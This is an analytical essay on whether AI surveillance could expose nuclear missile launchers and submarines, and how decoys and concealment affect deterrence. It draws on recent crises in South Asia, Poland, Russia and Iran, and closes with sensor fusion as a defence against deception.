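Decoys and camouflage that help a second-strike force survive could calm a crisis, because neither side would feel it had to strike first or lose its weapons. States hide their nuclear missiles mainly in submarines. Russia and China also carry some on mobile launchers, large trucks that can leave their bases. Many analysts fear that AI will make both the submarines and the trucks easy to find.

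### The fear that nothing can hide

In 1996 Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted that early in the next century it would be possible to find and target "anything that moves on the surface of the earth". Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, traces how this hope about conventional war became a worry about nuclear war. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms-control negotiator, wrote in 2021 that sensors everywhere, combined with automated analysis, were making retaliatory forces vulnerable. Paul Bracken had warned in FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) that this technology gave the United States and others a growing ability to attack nuclear forces even when they move.

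Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described how this might work in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides plenty of photographs for training a recognition model. The model can help by narrowing down where a launcher might be, even if it can't find the exact position. In most unclassified studies, the attacker uses nuclear warheads to bombard the whole area where a launcher might be, so a smaller area requires fewer warheads.

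Software would look for submarines by combining faint sounds, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and satellite radar images of wakes. The retired US general John Shanahan argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a system able to locate submarines reliably could make a state less confident that it can retaliate.

### Geist's reply

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, disputes this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. As Lin explains, Geist gives two reasons why more data will not give an attacker certainty. One is that some of the data will be false. To decide which reports to ignore, an analyst needs a theory about which sources are reliable, and cannot get that theory from the suspect data.

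The other reason, from computer science, is that the work of interpreting sensor reports can grow faster than computing power. The reports are usually consistent with many different arrangements of the enemy's forces. Each new report rules some of them out, but the software has to reconcile it with all the others. For example, there are about 10⁵³ ways to choose which 50 of 250 objects are launchers. If the software can classify each object separately, it needs only 250 judgements. The problem becomes hard when the evidence about different objects is linked, as when two trucks drive under the same bridge and either could come out first.

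Lin points out that this argument concerns the worst case. Ordinary cases may be much easier, and approximate answers often take far less computing. But an approximate answer is less useful to an attacker who has to destroy all of the enemy's launchers. A method that reliably found half of them would be very valuable in a conventional war but nearly useless for a disarming nuclear strike.

Geist expects AI to be most useful to the side that is hiding, and this argument seems stronger. A state knows its own launchers better than its enemy does, and can test decoys and camouflage against a simulated attacker before deploying them. The attacker has to plan without knowing what those tests revealed. Insight Turkey's review of the book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, describes the resulting systems as "fog-of-war machines", which combine faked images, false signals and physical objects designed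 to fool recognition models. Printed patterns have a poor record against real sensors, but the argument does not depend on them, because ordinary dummies and netting also create doubt.

### Fifty launchers and two hundred decoys

Suppose an attacker has located all 50 of a rival's launchers and has 100 weapons, each with a 95 per cent chance of destroying its target. (All the figures are invented.) The attacker aims two weapons at each launcher, so a launcher survives only if both fail. The average number of survivors is

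50 × 0.05² = 0.125

and there is an 88 per cent chance that none survive.

The rival now adds 200 decoys that the attacker cannot tell from launchers. The attacker spreads the 100 weapons at random over the 250 objects, one to each, so any given object has a 40 per cent chance of being a target. The average number of surviving launchers becomes

50 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) = 31

With bad luck it might be 25, which is still far too many for an attacker who hoped to escape retaliation.

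This result assumes that the decoys stay convincing. A dummy in Ukraine has to survive inspection only until the enemy shoots, but a nuclear rival can watch for months, and a truck that never needs fuel will eventually look suspicious. If the attacker exposes 5 per cent of the remaining decoys each month, the protection wears away:

| Time under observation | Decoys still convincing | Launchers that survive an attack |
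|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 31 |
| One year | 108 | 20 |
| Two years | 58 | 6 |
| Three years | 32 | 2 |

The owner can replace the decoys, or keep them in storage and bring them out only in a crisis. But Pimpale notes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons in peacetime. Decoys still in storage would not protect those launchers from a sudden attack on the garrisons.

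Once the launchers leave their garages, the attacker has much less time to study them, but may not need to. An attacker who watches a real launcher drive out and never loses sight of it can ignore every decoy on the road.

### Can a satellite follow a truck?

Breaking this continuous watch may be quite easy. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argues that earlier studies underestimated how well mobile missiles can survive because they assumed that their owners would operate them badly. Simple changes in how crews operate can let the missiles survive today's sensors, including radar satellites, and technical countermeasures should protect them into the near future.

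Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official interviewed with Winter-Levy, said crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, stop in tunnels, or drive on roads covered with netting. Radar satellites work through darkness and cloud, so moving at night or under cloud hides a launcher only from ordinary cameras, while a tunnel hides it from both. If a launcher and four identical decoys enter a tunnel and leave at intervals, an attacker who had tracked the launcher perfectly until then has a one in five chance of following the right truck.

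Even a launcher's correct position goes out of date while a weapon is on its way. A launcher driving at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of that position after half an hour, roughly the flight time of an intercontinental missile. That area is about 2,800 square kilometres, though roads and terrain would reduce it. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects that missiles fired from nearby submarines on low trajectories could arrive in 10 minutes. The radius would then be 10 kilometres and the area one ninth as large.

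For years the main evidence was the 1991 Gulf War, when American pilots had great difficulty finding Iraq's Scud missile launchers. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* argues that scholars have relied too heavily on that case, and that China's mobile missiles are less likely to survive an attack than policymakers might expect. Recent wars against Iran support this view up to a point. In June 2025 Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian launchers within days, according to FPRI's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). The missile researcher Fabian Hoffmann, quoted in Hvylya's *Israel Claims 300 Missile Launchers Destroyed*, calls that campaign arguably the first to hit mobile launchers successfully on a large scale.

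The results of the 2026 war are harder to interpret. On 11 March the head of Israel's armed forces said Iran had lost about two thirds of its launchers (Vilches Arguello, *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses*, 2026). Two days later, The Express Tribune relayed a Bloomberg report that the number had barely changed in a week of intensive bombing (*Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes*, 2026). In early April CNN reported an estimate that half the launchers were intact (Kogan, *50% of Iran's missile launchers remain intact*, 2026). This estimate counted launchers as intact if bombs had buried but not destroyed them, which may explain part of the difference.

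Nobody outside the governments involved can check these figures, partly because there is no reliable count of the launchers Iran had to begin with. The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran's ballistic missile crews* (2026) reports that the number of ballistic missiles Iran fired at the United Arab Emirates fell from as many as 165 on the first day to seven a few days later, which is firmer evidence that the attacks had some effect. Militarnyi's *U.S. Destroys Iranian Missile Launchers Disguised as Trucks* reports that the US military also released video of strikes on disguised launchers, but the video includes only disguises that failed, so it can't be used to estimate how many worked.

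Nuclear deterrence depends on how many launchers survive. If an attacker destroyed two thirds of the 50 launchers in the example, about 17 would be left to retaliate. The forces hunting launchers in Iran also had advantages that an attacker on Russia or China might lack. They had aircraft overhead for weeks, and the launchers gave away their positions by firing. But they used conventional weapons, which have to hit the launcher itself, whereas a nuclear warhead only has to land nearby.

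Submarines are probably safer than trucks. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) finds that of the technologies under debate, only AI applied to passive sonar (which listens for the submarine's own noise) can improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. Pimpale disagrees, expecting large groups of satellites to find submarines by their wakes or with lasers, and underwater drones to follow them. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues were also pessimistic in an older Australian study, *Transparent Oceans?*, whose subtitle warns that the task of staying hidden "May Be Insuperable".

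The hiding side can use many of the same devices. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that Russia and China keep their missile submarines close to home, where they can install sensors to detect approaching hunters more easily than the United States can install sensors to detect the submarines. They can also use jamming and false sounds. Stefanick expects that, for at least 20 years, new technology will protect these submarines more than it threatens them.

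### An attacker who does not know it is uncertain

The 31 surviving launchers deter an attack only if the attacker expects them to survive. Suppose the attacker's software labels 50 of the 250 objects as launchers with high confidence, but its choices are no better than chance, so only about 10 are real. The attacker aims two weapons at each of the 50 and expects 0.125 launchers to survive. About 40 actually survive because of the decoys, but the decoys do not prevent the war because the attacker trusted the software's labels.

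A little doubt would be enough to change the calculation. If the attacker sees a 10 per cent chance that the list is worthless in this way, the expected number of survivors rises to

0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 × 40 = 4.1

Lalwani asks whether an American president would accept without question that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons "with 100% certainty". Winter-Levy adds that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against the real target. These are good reasons to expect a leader to doubt the system, but only if advisers explain how the software might be wrong.

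The hiding side may therefore be better off if the rival knows that decoys exist but not which objects are decoys. A secret decoy programme may work well during an attack but do nothing to discourage one. Stefanick makes a similar point about submarines, arguing that their owners have to convince the adversary that the submarines would survive.

### An attacker who builds more weapons

The attacker could also respond to 200 decoys by adding 400 weapons. With 500 in all, it could again aim two at every object, and the average number of survivors would return to 0.125. The attacker has to buy two weapons for each decoy, so the hiding side spends less as long as a decoy costs less than two weapons.

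Pimpale argues that AI could overturn such comparisons by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could automate most of the design and office work behind its missiles, satellites and interceptors, cutting their cost to about a tenth, while its rival's costs stayed the same. The rival could add silos, submarines and launchers, but each one might cost more to build than the leading country would spend to neutralise it.

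The evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is thin. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend between roughly half and 70 per cent of their money on research and administration. If AI did all that work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, manufacturing costs would also have to fall by about two thirds or more. Pimpale argues that they could fall a long way, because a satellite part that sells for more than $100,000 may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

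Decoys might still be worth their cost even if Pimpale is right. If the price of a weapon falls from $10 million today to $1 million, a decoy still pays for itself at anything under $2 million. A dummy truck should cost less than that, though one that has to deceive a rival for months also needs heat, radio traffic, guards and a plausible routine. The larger danger in Pimpale's argument is that an attacker with better AI may learn to recognise each new decoy faster than the other side can design the next one.

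### What concealment hides from the other side

A government that fears attack watches for signs of preparation, such as launchers leaving their garrisons. If its rival keeps launchers and decoys moving constantly, the government loses that warning sign. Pictures would look the same whether the rival was protecting its forces or preparing to use them. An attacker could also disguise its weapons as something harmless. In the longer version of the argument, Pimpale imagines a country passing off orbiting nuclear weapons as satellites for a space data centre.

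Lonergan (2025) argues in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that deterrence is more likely to fail when states have poor information about each other, so AI that helped governments judge a rival's intentions would strengthen deterrence. Geist's argument requires the attacker to be uncertain about where the weapons are, and it is hard to create that uncertainty without also making the attacker less sure of the owner's intentions.

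The effect of deception on a crisis also depends on which sensors a state deceives. A dummy launcher in a forest makes an attack less likely to succeed without affecting the rival's early-warning radars. False signals sent into those radars could make the rival think that missiles are on their way and strike first out of fear. Geist's fog-of-war machines, as Insight Turkey describes them, include both kinds of deception. Geist's book predicts that states will "seek security by impairing their adversaries' situational awareness", but a rival that cannot see what is happening may be more frightened as well as less able to attack.

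The distinction is clearest when a state wants to hide from satellites. Netting over a road obscures the enemy's view of that road. Shooting down the satellite would also, as Lalwani notes, create a gap in surveillance during which launchers could move, but it would look like the start of a war.

Decoys cause a different problem for arms control because they make limits on launchers hard to verify. Suppose a treaty allows a country 50 launchers, and it secretly has 60, hidden among 190 decoys. From above, the other side sees 250 objects, just as it would if the country had 50 launchers and 200 decoys. If inspectors opened 25 objects at random, they would find on average six launchers in the country that cheats and five in the one that complies, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Opening all 250 would settle the matter, but it would also reveal where every launcher was until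 the owner moved them.

The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on missile numbers banned deliberate concealment that would prevent either side from checking the other's compliance by satellite. Insight Turkey criticises Geist's book for offering no specific advice on arms control, a serious gap given that Geist welcomes concealment.

### Confidence in one's own hiding places

The hiding side can never be sure that its decoys work, because it can test them against its own simulated attacker, as Geist suggests, but not against the rival's actual software. In the example, a government might think it equally likely that 31 launchers or only two would survive an attack. If it plans for the worse case, it will feel little safer for having the decoys. Pimpale expects that governments that merely believe AI is weakening their deterrent will build more weapons, shorten the time they allow for decisions, and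 rely more on launching as soon as they receive a warning.

Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, predicts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that states confident in their second-strike forces will take fewer risks with automation, because they need not accept unreliable AI in exchange for speed. The paper suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to make that trade. By this reasoning, concealment that a state trusts would make a crisis safer both by discouraging the attacker and by reducing the state's temptation to automate its warning or launch decisions.

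Horowitz also expects the danger to change as a technology ages. Early on, people tend to think it works better than it does. After accidents and disappointments, they may trust it too little, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading guns to better rifles. With experience, they judge it more accurately. Horowitz considers the first period the most dangerous for nuclear stability, partly because armed forces may think AI surveillance gives them an advantage and take more risks in a crisis. An attacker would also be most likely to believe a false list of 50 launchers during this period.

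Horowitz acknowledges that not every technology follows this path. In discussing the role of confidence, the article contrasts American officials, who sound unenthusiastic about using AI for core nuclear tasks, with Russia, which is interested in uncrewed submarines and bombers that would carry nuclear weapons. But Horowitz attributes Russia's interest to its weaker conventional forces, which is different from doubting that it could retaliate. A better test would be a state that lost confidence in its hiding places while its conventional strength stayed the same.

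## What has deception done in real crises?

Two of the best-known nuclear false alarms began without any attempt to deceive. On 26 September 1983, satellites of the Soviet warning system Oko recorded sunlight reflected from high clouds, and the system's software classified it as the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations between the superpowers were very tense, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people. But Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that the United States would start a war with five missiles, and Soviet ground radars showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, and as far as anyone knows the Soviet leadership never had to consider retaliating.

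Oko's software did not use machine learning, but a modern recognition model might make a similar mistake. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, developers would have to train such a model on simulated attacks, because no large set of real ones exists. An unusual reflection could easily be unlike anything in the training data.

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a large research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. It looked to Russian radar crews like a missile fired from an American submarine. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the crews had not received the message. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Within minutes, further tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Specialists still disagree about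 how serious the danger was, and some think Yeltsin exaggerated it.

In 1983 the software mistook sunlight for missile launches. In 1995 the radars correctly measured a real rocket, but the crews had not received the message that would have explained it. In both cases, people were not under fire and could check the alarm against evidence that nobody had tampered with. Officers in India and Pakistan had neither advantage in May 2025.

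### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites it called terrorist infrastructure, beginning what Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* calls the most dangerous crisis between the two countries in 25 years. Pakistan says it shot down six Indian aircraft in response. The Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025), an early reconstruction of the fighting, finds evidence for up to four. India has not said how many it lost, but says no pilots died.

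According to India, Pakistan sent drones towards fifteen places in northern and western India the following night, and a second wave came the night after. *Battlefield Lessons of Operation Sindoor* (Ladwig, 2026) cites estimates of more than 300 drones in the first wave and about 600 in the second, with cheap decoys flying among more capable attack drones. Ladwig thinks Pakistan wanted Indian crews to switch on their radars and reveal their positions. The crews used their radars sparingly and relied heavily on optical sensors, civilian reports and upgraded old guns.

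The drone estimates come from the historian Adrien Fontanellaz, whose study for a Swiss research centre also concluded that India won clear air superiority, as ThePrint reports. In *Analysing the Misreading of Operational Outcomes*, a Pakistani rebuttal, Bilal (2026) objects that the study amplifies India's version of events.

Until the last night of the fighting, Pakistan denied sending any drones. Videos show Indian guns and missiles firing on both nights, so India was shooting at something, but the Stimson Center found no pictures of drone wreckage in India from the following mornings.

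This denial may have raised tension more than the decoys did. When India attacked Pakistani air-defence radars on 8 May, it described the attack as a reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity". But Pakistan's government had told its people that there was nothing to reply to. According to the Stimson Center, some members of the country's elite complained privately that Pakistan should already have hit back. The denial cannot have misled Pakistan's leaders, who knew whether they had sent the drones, but it probably increased the pressure on them to retaliate.

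India used decoys too. Wreckage photographed in Pakistan appears to include Israeli-made Harpy and Harop drones, which home in on radar transmissions, and British-made Banshee target drones. The Banshees were probably decoys, as the Royal Australian Air Force's *The Four-Day Near-Peer Air War* also concludes. The Week's *Inside India's SEAD mission* (2025) reports that India sent pilotless aircraft disguised as fighters to lure Pakistan's radars before launching its larger strikes on 10 May.

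An anonymous Pakistani defence source says in The News' *How Pakistan thwarted India's attempt to destroy its air defences* (2025) that this failed because crews switched off their radars and used jamming and guns against the drones. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a radar that is switched off survives but cannot warn of a missile, and preventing that warning is much of what the attacker wanted. The same source says that Pakistani drones exposed an Indian S-400 air-defence battery, which a Pakistani jet then hit. The Stimson Center finds almost no evidence for this claim.

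Nobody has published a radar recording that shows a crew mistaking a Banshee for a fighter. India's air-defence networks merged reports from many sensors into one picture, but it is unclear from public accounts whether recognition software identified any of the objects in it.

The most dangerous moment came early on 10 May, when Indian missiles hit Nur Khan air base, near Islamabad. The headquarters that plans Pakistan's use of nuclear weapons is in the same military district, but over a kilometre away. NDTV's *Had 30-45 Seconds To React* reports that Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said the armed forces had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos cruise missile might carry a nuclear warhead. The essay *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* treats this figure as unverified.

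If Sanaullah is right, Pakistan recognised the missile very late. A BrahMos flies at about a kilometre a second, so 30 to 45 seconds covers only the last 30 to 45 kilometres of its flight. Crews may have switched off their radars to protect them from drones, or the missile may have flown too low to be noticed until it was close. No public evidence shows which happened. If the crews did switch off their radars, the decoys and radar-hunting drones sent to protect a conventional strike also shortened the time Pakistan had to decide whether the strike was nuclear.

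Less than an hour before the blasts at Nur Khan, Pakistan's military spokesman announced that India had fired six missiles, all of which had landed in India. There is no evidence that this happened. The Stimson Center suggests that Pakistan either wanted a pretext for firing its own ballistic missiles or had misread signs of India's coming attack. If Pakistan misread the signs, this was the closest thing in the crisis to a false warning of attack.

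Rumours also spread that India had bombed a nuclear weapons store in the Kirana Hills, near Sargodha air base. India denied it, and the Stimson Center found little support for the story beyond false posts about radiation leaks and video of unknown origin. Ladwig writes that satellite images later confirmed strikes on the entrances to underground complexes near the Sargodha and Murid bases, but sees no evidence that India was targeting nuclear weapons.

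The fighting ended that afternoon. American officials had become alarmed the day before, for reasons they have not fully explained, and Vice-President JD Vance had called the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi. Secretary of State Marco Rubio then spoke to both sides. In the morning, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart but could not reach him, reportedly because the Indian officer was in a meeting. The two agreed to a ceasefire over their hotline a few hours later. Donald Trump credits American mediation, while India says the two countries settled the matter between themselves.

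*Unpacking the May 2025 India-Pakistan Crisis* (McClafferty, 2026) draws on interviews with 30 experts and former diplomats and officers from the two countries. McClafferty concludes that both governments escalated mainly on purpose, because each saw little reason for anyone to use nuclear weapons first and believed it could control any other escalation. He also concludes that accidental and inadvertent escalation remained serious risks but did not occur. This is a little overstated, because the Indian radar strikes of 8 May were close to inadvertent escalation. India presented them as a measured reply, but many Pakistanis saw attacks on Karachi and Lahore, their two largest cities, as a step up.

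### Drones over Poland, September 2025

During a large Russian raid on Ukraine on the night of 9 September 2025, drones flew into Poland, mostly from Belarus. Prime Minister Donald Tusk counted 21, according to the Arms Control Association's *NATO Downs Russian Drones over Poland*. Sikorski (2025), in *Statement by Deputy Prime Minister Sikorski on the violation of Polish airspace*, reported 19 breaches. Polish and Dutch aircraft shot down at least three of the drones. Nobody was hurt, but falling debris, probably from a NATO interceptor missile rather than a drone, damaged a house near Lublin.

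The wreckage looked like that of Gerberas, foam drones that Russia often uses as decoys. TWZ's *After Unprecedented Night Of Downing Drones Over Poland* noted at the time that it was unclear whether these were armed, because Russia can also fit the Gerbera with explosives. New Eastern Europe (2025) treats them as unarmed decoys.

No public account suggests that software misclassified anything. The drones were real and in Polish airspace, so the radar detections were correct. The uncertainty was about why the drones were there, which a better recognition model could not have resolved.

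Sikorski said that Polish and NATO air forces thought Russia had deliberately aimed the drones at Poland. Russia denied this and implied that the drones did not have the range. Belarus said that jamming had knocked drones off course. Jamming and spoofing do divert drones, so a few could have strayed, but it would be surprising if about twenty strayed into the same country in one night. The Jamestown Foundation's *Moscow Downplays Drone Incursion on Poland* argues that Russia timed the incursion to coincide with heavy raids on western Ukraine so that it could plausibly deny intent. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, called Russia's behaviour reckless that day but said that a full assessment was still under way, The Washington Times (2025) reported.

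The Polish government's *Poland moves to invoke NATO Article 4 after airspace violation* (2025) reports that Tusk linked the drones to Zapad, a Russian-Belarusian military exercise due to begin two days later. Tusk feared for the Suwałki Gap, the narrow strip of land connecting Poland to Lithuania. Poland had already announced that it would close its border with Belarus. It now closed part of its airspace, told people in the east to stay indoors, and asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can request when it feels threatened. It did not invoke Article 5, which treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. Two days later, NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation to strengthen air defence along its eastern border.

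Poland did not shoot down all of the drones. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that pilots may have concentrated on those carrying warheads and ignored the decoys. But if all the drones were unarmed, the pilots cannot have correctly distinguished armed drones from decoys. They may instead have fired only where falling wreckage was unlikely to hurt anyone, or have failed to intercept the rest.

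Russia may have learned something from the incursion, whatever its intention. New Eastern Europe lists possible aims including measuring the speed and scale of NATO's response and collecting electronic intelligence. American-made fighters, an Italian radar aircraft and German Patriot batteries took part in the response, so Russia had plenty to observe.

The incident stayed small partly because nobody died. New Eastern Europe warns that governments would face a harder problem if an unarmed drone crashed and killed people or caused serious damage. If a NATO missile fired at a harmless decoy had killed the people in the damaged house near Lublin, Poland would have had to decide how much of the blame belonged to Russia.

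### Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers, June 2025

Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025 depended on deceiving people. Its security service, the SBU, hid small drones in wooden containers on lorries. According to NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, local drivers who did not know what they were carrying took them to within 5 to 10 kilometres of Russian air bases. The container roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine used 117 drones, which had a range of little more than ten kilometres. Russia must have considered the bases safe, because some were thousands of kilometres from the border.

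Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) finds that Ukraine damaged or destroyed aircraft at four bases. An attack on a fifth, Ukrainka, failed when the munitions exploded on the way. The SBU said it hit 41 aircraft and 34 per cent of Russia's strategic cruise-missile carriers. Independent estimates are much lower. The Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* puts the likely losses at seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and a cargo plane, and American officials said about ten aircraft were destroyed.

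Part of this gap exists because an aircraft can be hit without being destroyed, but the 34 per cent also doesn't fit Janes's count of 129 Russian bombers able to carry cruise missiles before the attack. Thirty-four per cent of those would be 44, more than all the aircraft the SBU said it had hit, so the SBU must have started from a smaller number. The 11 bombers in the Arms Control Association's estimate are about 9 per cent of Janes's count.

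Several reports credited artificial intelligence with the success. OSW's *Ukraine deals blow to Russian strategic aviation* (2025) reported that the drones had an AI-based guidance system. In the SBU's fuller description, relayed in hromadske's *Ukraine's SBU releases drone footage of Spiderweb strikes on Russian strategic aircraft*, AI had a smaller role. Operators steered the drones, and algorithms could keep them on a planned route and set off the warhead if the signal failed. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Reveals Exclusive Footage of Massive Drone Attack on Russian Strategic Bombers* reported that only some of the drones could switch to this autonomous mode.

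A drone can follow a planned route to a parked aircraft without recognising it. To judge the software, outsiders would need to know how many drones lost their signal and what those drones then hit. Litnarovych's *Museum Bombers Reportedly Helped Ukraine Strike Russian Air Bases* repeats a report that Ukraine had trained recognition models on old Soviet bombers in a museum in Poltava. This is plausible, since the museum has the right types and developers could photograph them from every angle. But the report comes from a single outlet, Clash Report, and does not show that a model selected any target.

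For the same reason, the attack is a poor test of Russia's own deceptions. Tyres on a wing may confuse a recognition model, but they are unlikely to stop an operator who can see the whole bomber on a screen. There is also no good public evidence that any of the drones struck a dummy or a painted outline.

The attack is more informative about nuclear restraint. Russia's bombers can carry nuclear weapons, and its published doctrine, revised in 2024, allows nuclear use in reply to an attack on military sites that would disrupt its nuclear response. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump that Russia would have to respond. Russia then launched large raids with conventional missiles and drones, which it described as retaliation, and the war went on much as before.

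Russia's deliberations are secret, but several facts may explain its reaction. Most of its bombers were undamaged, as were its missile submarines and land-based missiles, so it could still retaliate against anyone. It was also using the same bombers to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine, which gave Ukraine an obvious motive other than disarming Russia. And Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, claimed responsibility almost at once. Russia would have had far more to fear if drones of unknown origin had hit the same aircraft during a standoff with the United States.

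### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The best-documented decoys in the Iran conflict were real American bombers. According to General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, one group of B-2s flew west over the Pacific as a decoy while another flew east to attack Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025. Amateur flight trackers and journalists noticed the westbound aircraft, as the planners presumably intended. Caine said that Iran did not appear to have fired at the attackers on their way in. It is unclear whether the decoys contributed to this, since Israel had been bombing Iran's air defences for more than a week.

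Iran responded the next day by firing missiles at an American air base in Qatar, after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed. The deception helped make the attack a surprise, but Iran knew afterwards exactly who had attacked it and what they had hit, so it could choose a limited response.

Claims about decoys in the 2026 war come mainly from the two sides' own publicity. In July, Press TV's *Empty crates, decoys and desperation* (2026) used strike footage to argue that American aircraft were hitting empty crates, abandoned boats and decoys because they had run out of real targets. Press TV, an Iranian state broadcaster, chose the examples, so they are no better a guide to how often decoys worked than the American videos of disguised launchers. Neither set of pictures shows whether Maven or any other software had labelled the objects as targets.

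Newdick and Rogoway (2026), in *ADM-160 Miniature Air Launched Decoy Wreckage A Reminder Of Ongoing Spying*, describe wreckage reported that September as the clearest sign so far that American forces are using the MALD, a radar decoy, around Iran. They connect its use to the need to keep track of Iran's battered air defences. An air-defence crew that responds to a MALD reveals that its radar still works, but the wreckage does not prove that any crew responded, because a MALD also comes down when it runs out of fuel.

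Such flights would be riskier if the United States continued them after it had stopped bombing. An Iranian officer who saw several false aircraft approaching would have good reason to think the attacks had resumed, especially because decoys have often preceded real aircraft.

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, US Central Command said. All six crew members ejected safely. The command said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time, which could explain why the defenders were ready to fire at anything that looked hostile. This was a false engagement, but no public finding attributes it to Iranian decoys or spoofing, or to a recognition model.

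Losses of this kind are unlikely to widen a war because the victims are on the same side as the shooter, which leaves nobody to retaliate against. A similar loss occurred in an earlier crisis between nuclear powers, when India shot down one of its own helicopters during a 2019 confrontation with Pakistan. India's air force chief later called this a big mistake.

Iran also strained American defences with real weapons. In *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses*, Turse (2026) reports that Iran was combining attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while the United States ran short of interceptors. When armed drones are this cheap, decoys add less, because defenders have to shoot at the real ones anyway. In *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower*, Scanlon (2026) reports that Iran hit radars, satellite communications and aircraft at American bases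 in five Gulf states. Each lost radar leaves defenders with one fewer way to check a doubtful track, so these strikes may have made later mistakes more likely.

The war spread to other countries because Iran deliberately attacked the bases there. Nothing published so far suggests that a decoy or a false signal caused the spread.

### Deaths, denials and missing cases

Nobody has published evidence that deception fooled a recognition model in any of the four recent cases. As far as is publicly known, no shot fired in response to a decoy killed anyone on the other side. The cases therefore do not test the sequence that appears most dangerous in wargames, in which a decoy leads a crew to fire at an opponent's crewed aircraft.

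Denials had opposite effects in Poland and South Asia. Russia's denial, though weak, left NATO free to treat the incursion as something less than an attack. Pakistan's denial made an Indian counterattack look like aggression to the Pakistani public. The effects probably differed because India struck back and the denial of the original incident removed its justification, whereas NATO did not strike back and so had no reply to justify. Uncrewed decoys make denial easier because there is no captured pilot to disprove it.

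It would be a mistake to infer from these crises that the danger is small. Suppose that each of the six incidents, including the alarms of 1983 and 1995, had a one in ten chance of leading to nuclear war. The chance that all six would pass without one is

0.9⁶ = 0.53

so the record would look the same more often than not, even if the risk had been that high. The incidents are also a biased sample. Researchers can interview the officers and read the statements because the crises ended and the governments survived. A crisis that ended in nuclear war might leave few people able to explain which warning had been false.

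Secrecy distorts the evidence further, because the victim of a trick that still works may never find out why its defences failed. Caine revealed the Pacific decoys within hours, but the United States had finished that attack and may have wanted the credit. Governments also bias the record in the other direction, because they boast about clever tricks and seldom mention decoys that nobody noticed. Wreckage rarely shows whether a decoy worked, since a Banshee that a Pakistani crew ignored would look much the same on the ground as one that made a crew reveal its radar.

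## What would make deception less dangerous?

A printed patch can hide a truck from a camera without changing the truck's radar echo or radio traffic. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend sensor fusion as a defence against patches. In their scenario, software looks for a valuable target using a camera, an imaging radar and a receiver that intercepts communications, and a person reviews the combined results. They did not test this combination, and base their recommendation on how hard it would be to fool all three sensors at once.

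### Combining sensors

How much fusion helps depends on how many sensors have to agree. Suppose that each of three sensors recognises 80 per cent of real launchers and takes 20 per cent of decoys for launchers, and that their errors are independent. (The figures are invented.)

| Rule for raising an alarm | Real launchers reported | Decoys reported |
|---|---|---|
| Any one sensor | 99% | 49% |
| Two of the three | 90% | 10% |
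| All three | 51% | 1% |

A two-out-of-three vote does better than a single sensor in both columns. But if one false signal feeds two of the sensors, they make the same mistake about decoys 20 per cent of the time and outvote the third, so the vote is no better than a single sensor at rejecting decoys.

Software that combines probabilities can overstate the chance of an attack by counting one false signal twice. Suppose a report is five times as likely during an attack as at other times, and the chance of attack beforehand was 5 per cent. One report raises the chance to 21 per cent, and two independent reports raise it to 57 per cent. If both reports come from the same false signal, the chance should still be 21 per cent, but software that treats them as independent will give 57 per cent.

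Sensors can also fail together without sharing a signal. Zhang and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and two of the three failed to recognise the pedestrian, a woman walking her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote among the sensors would have failed too. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its label for her at least six times. Each time it discarded its record of her movement, which it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

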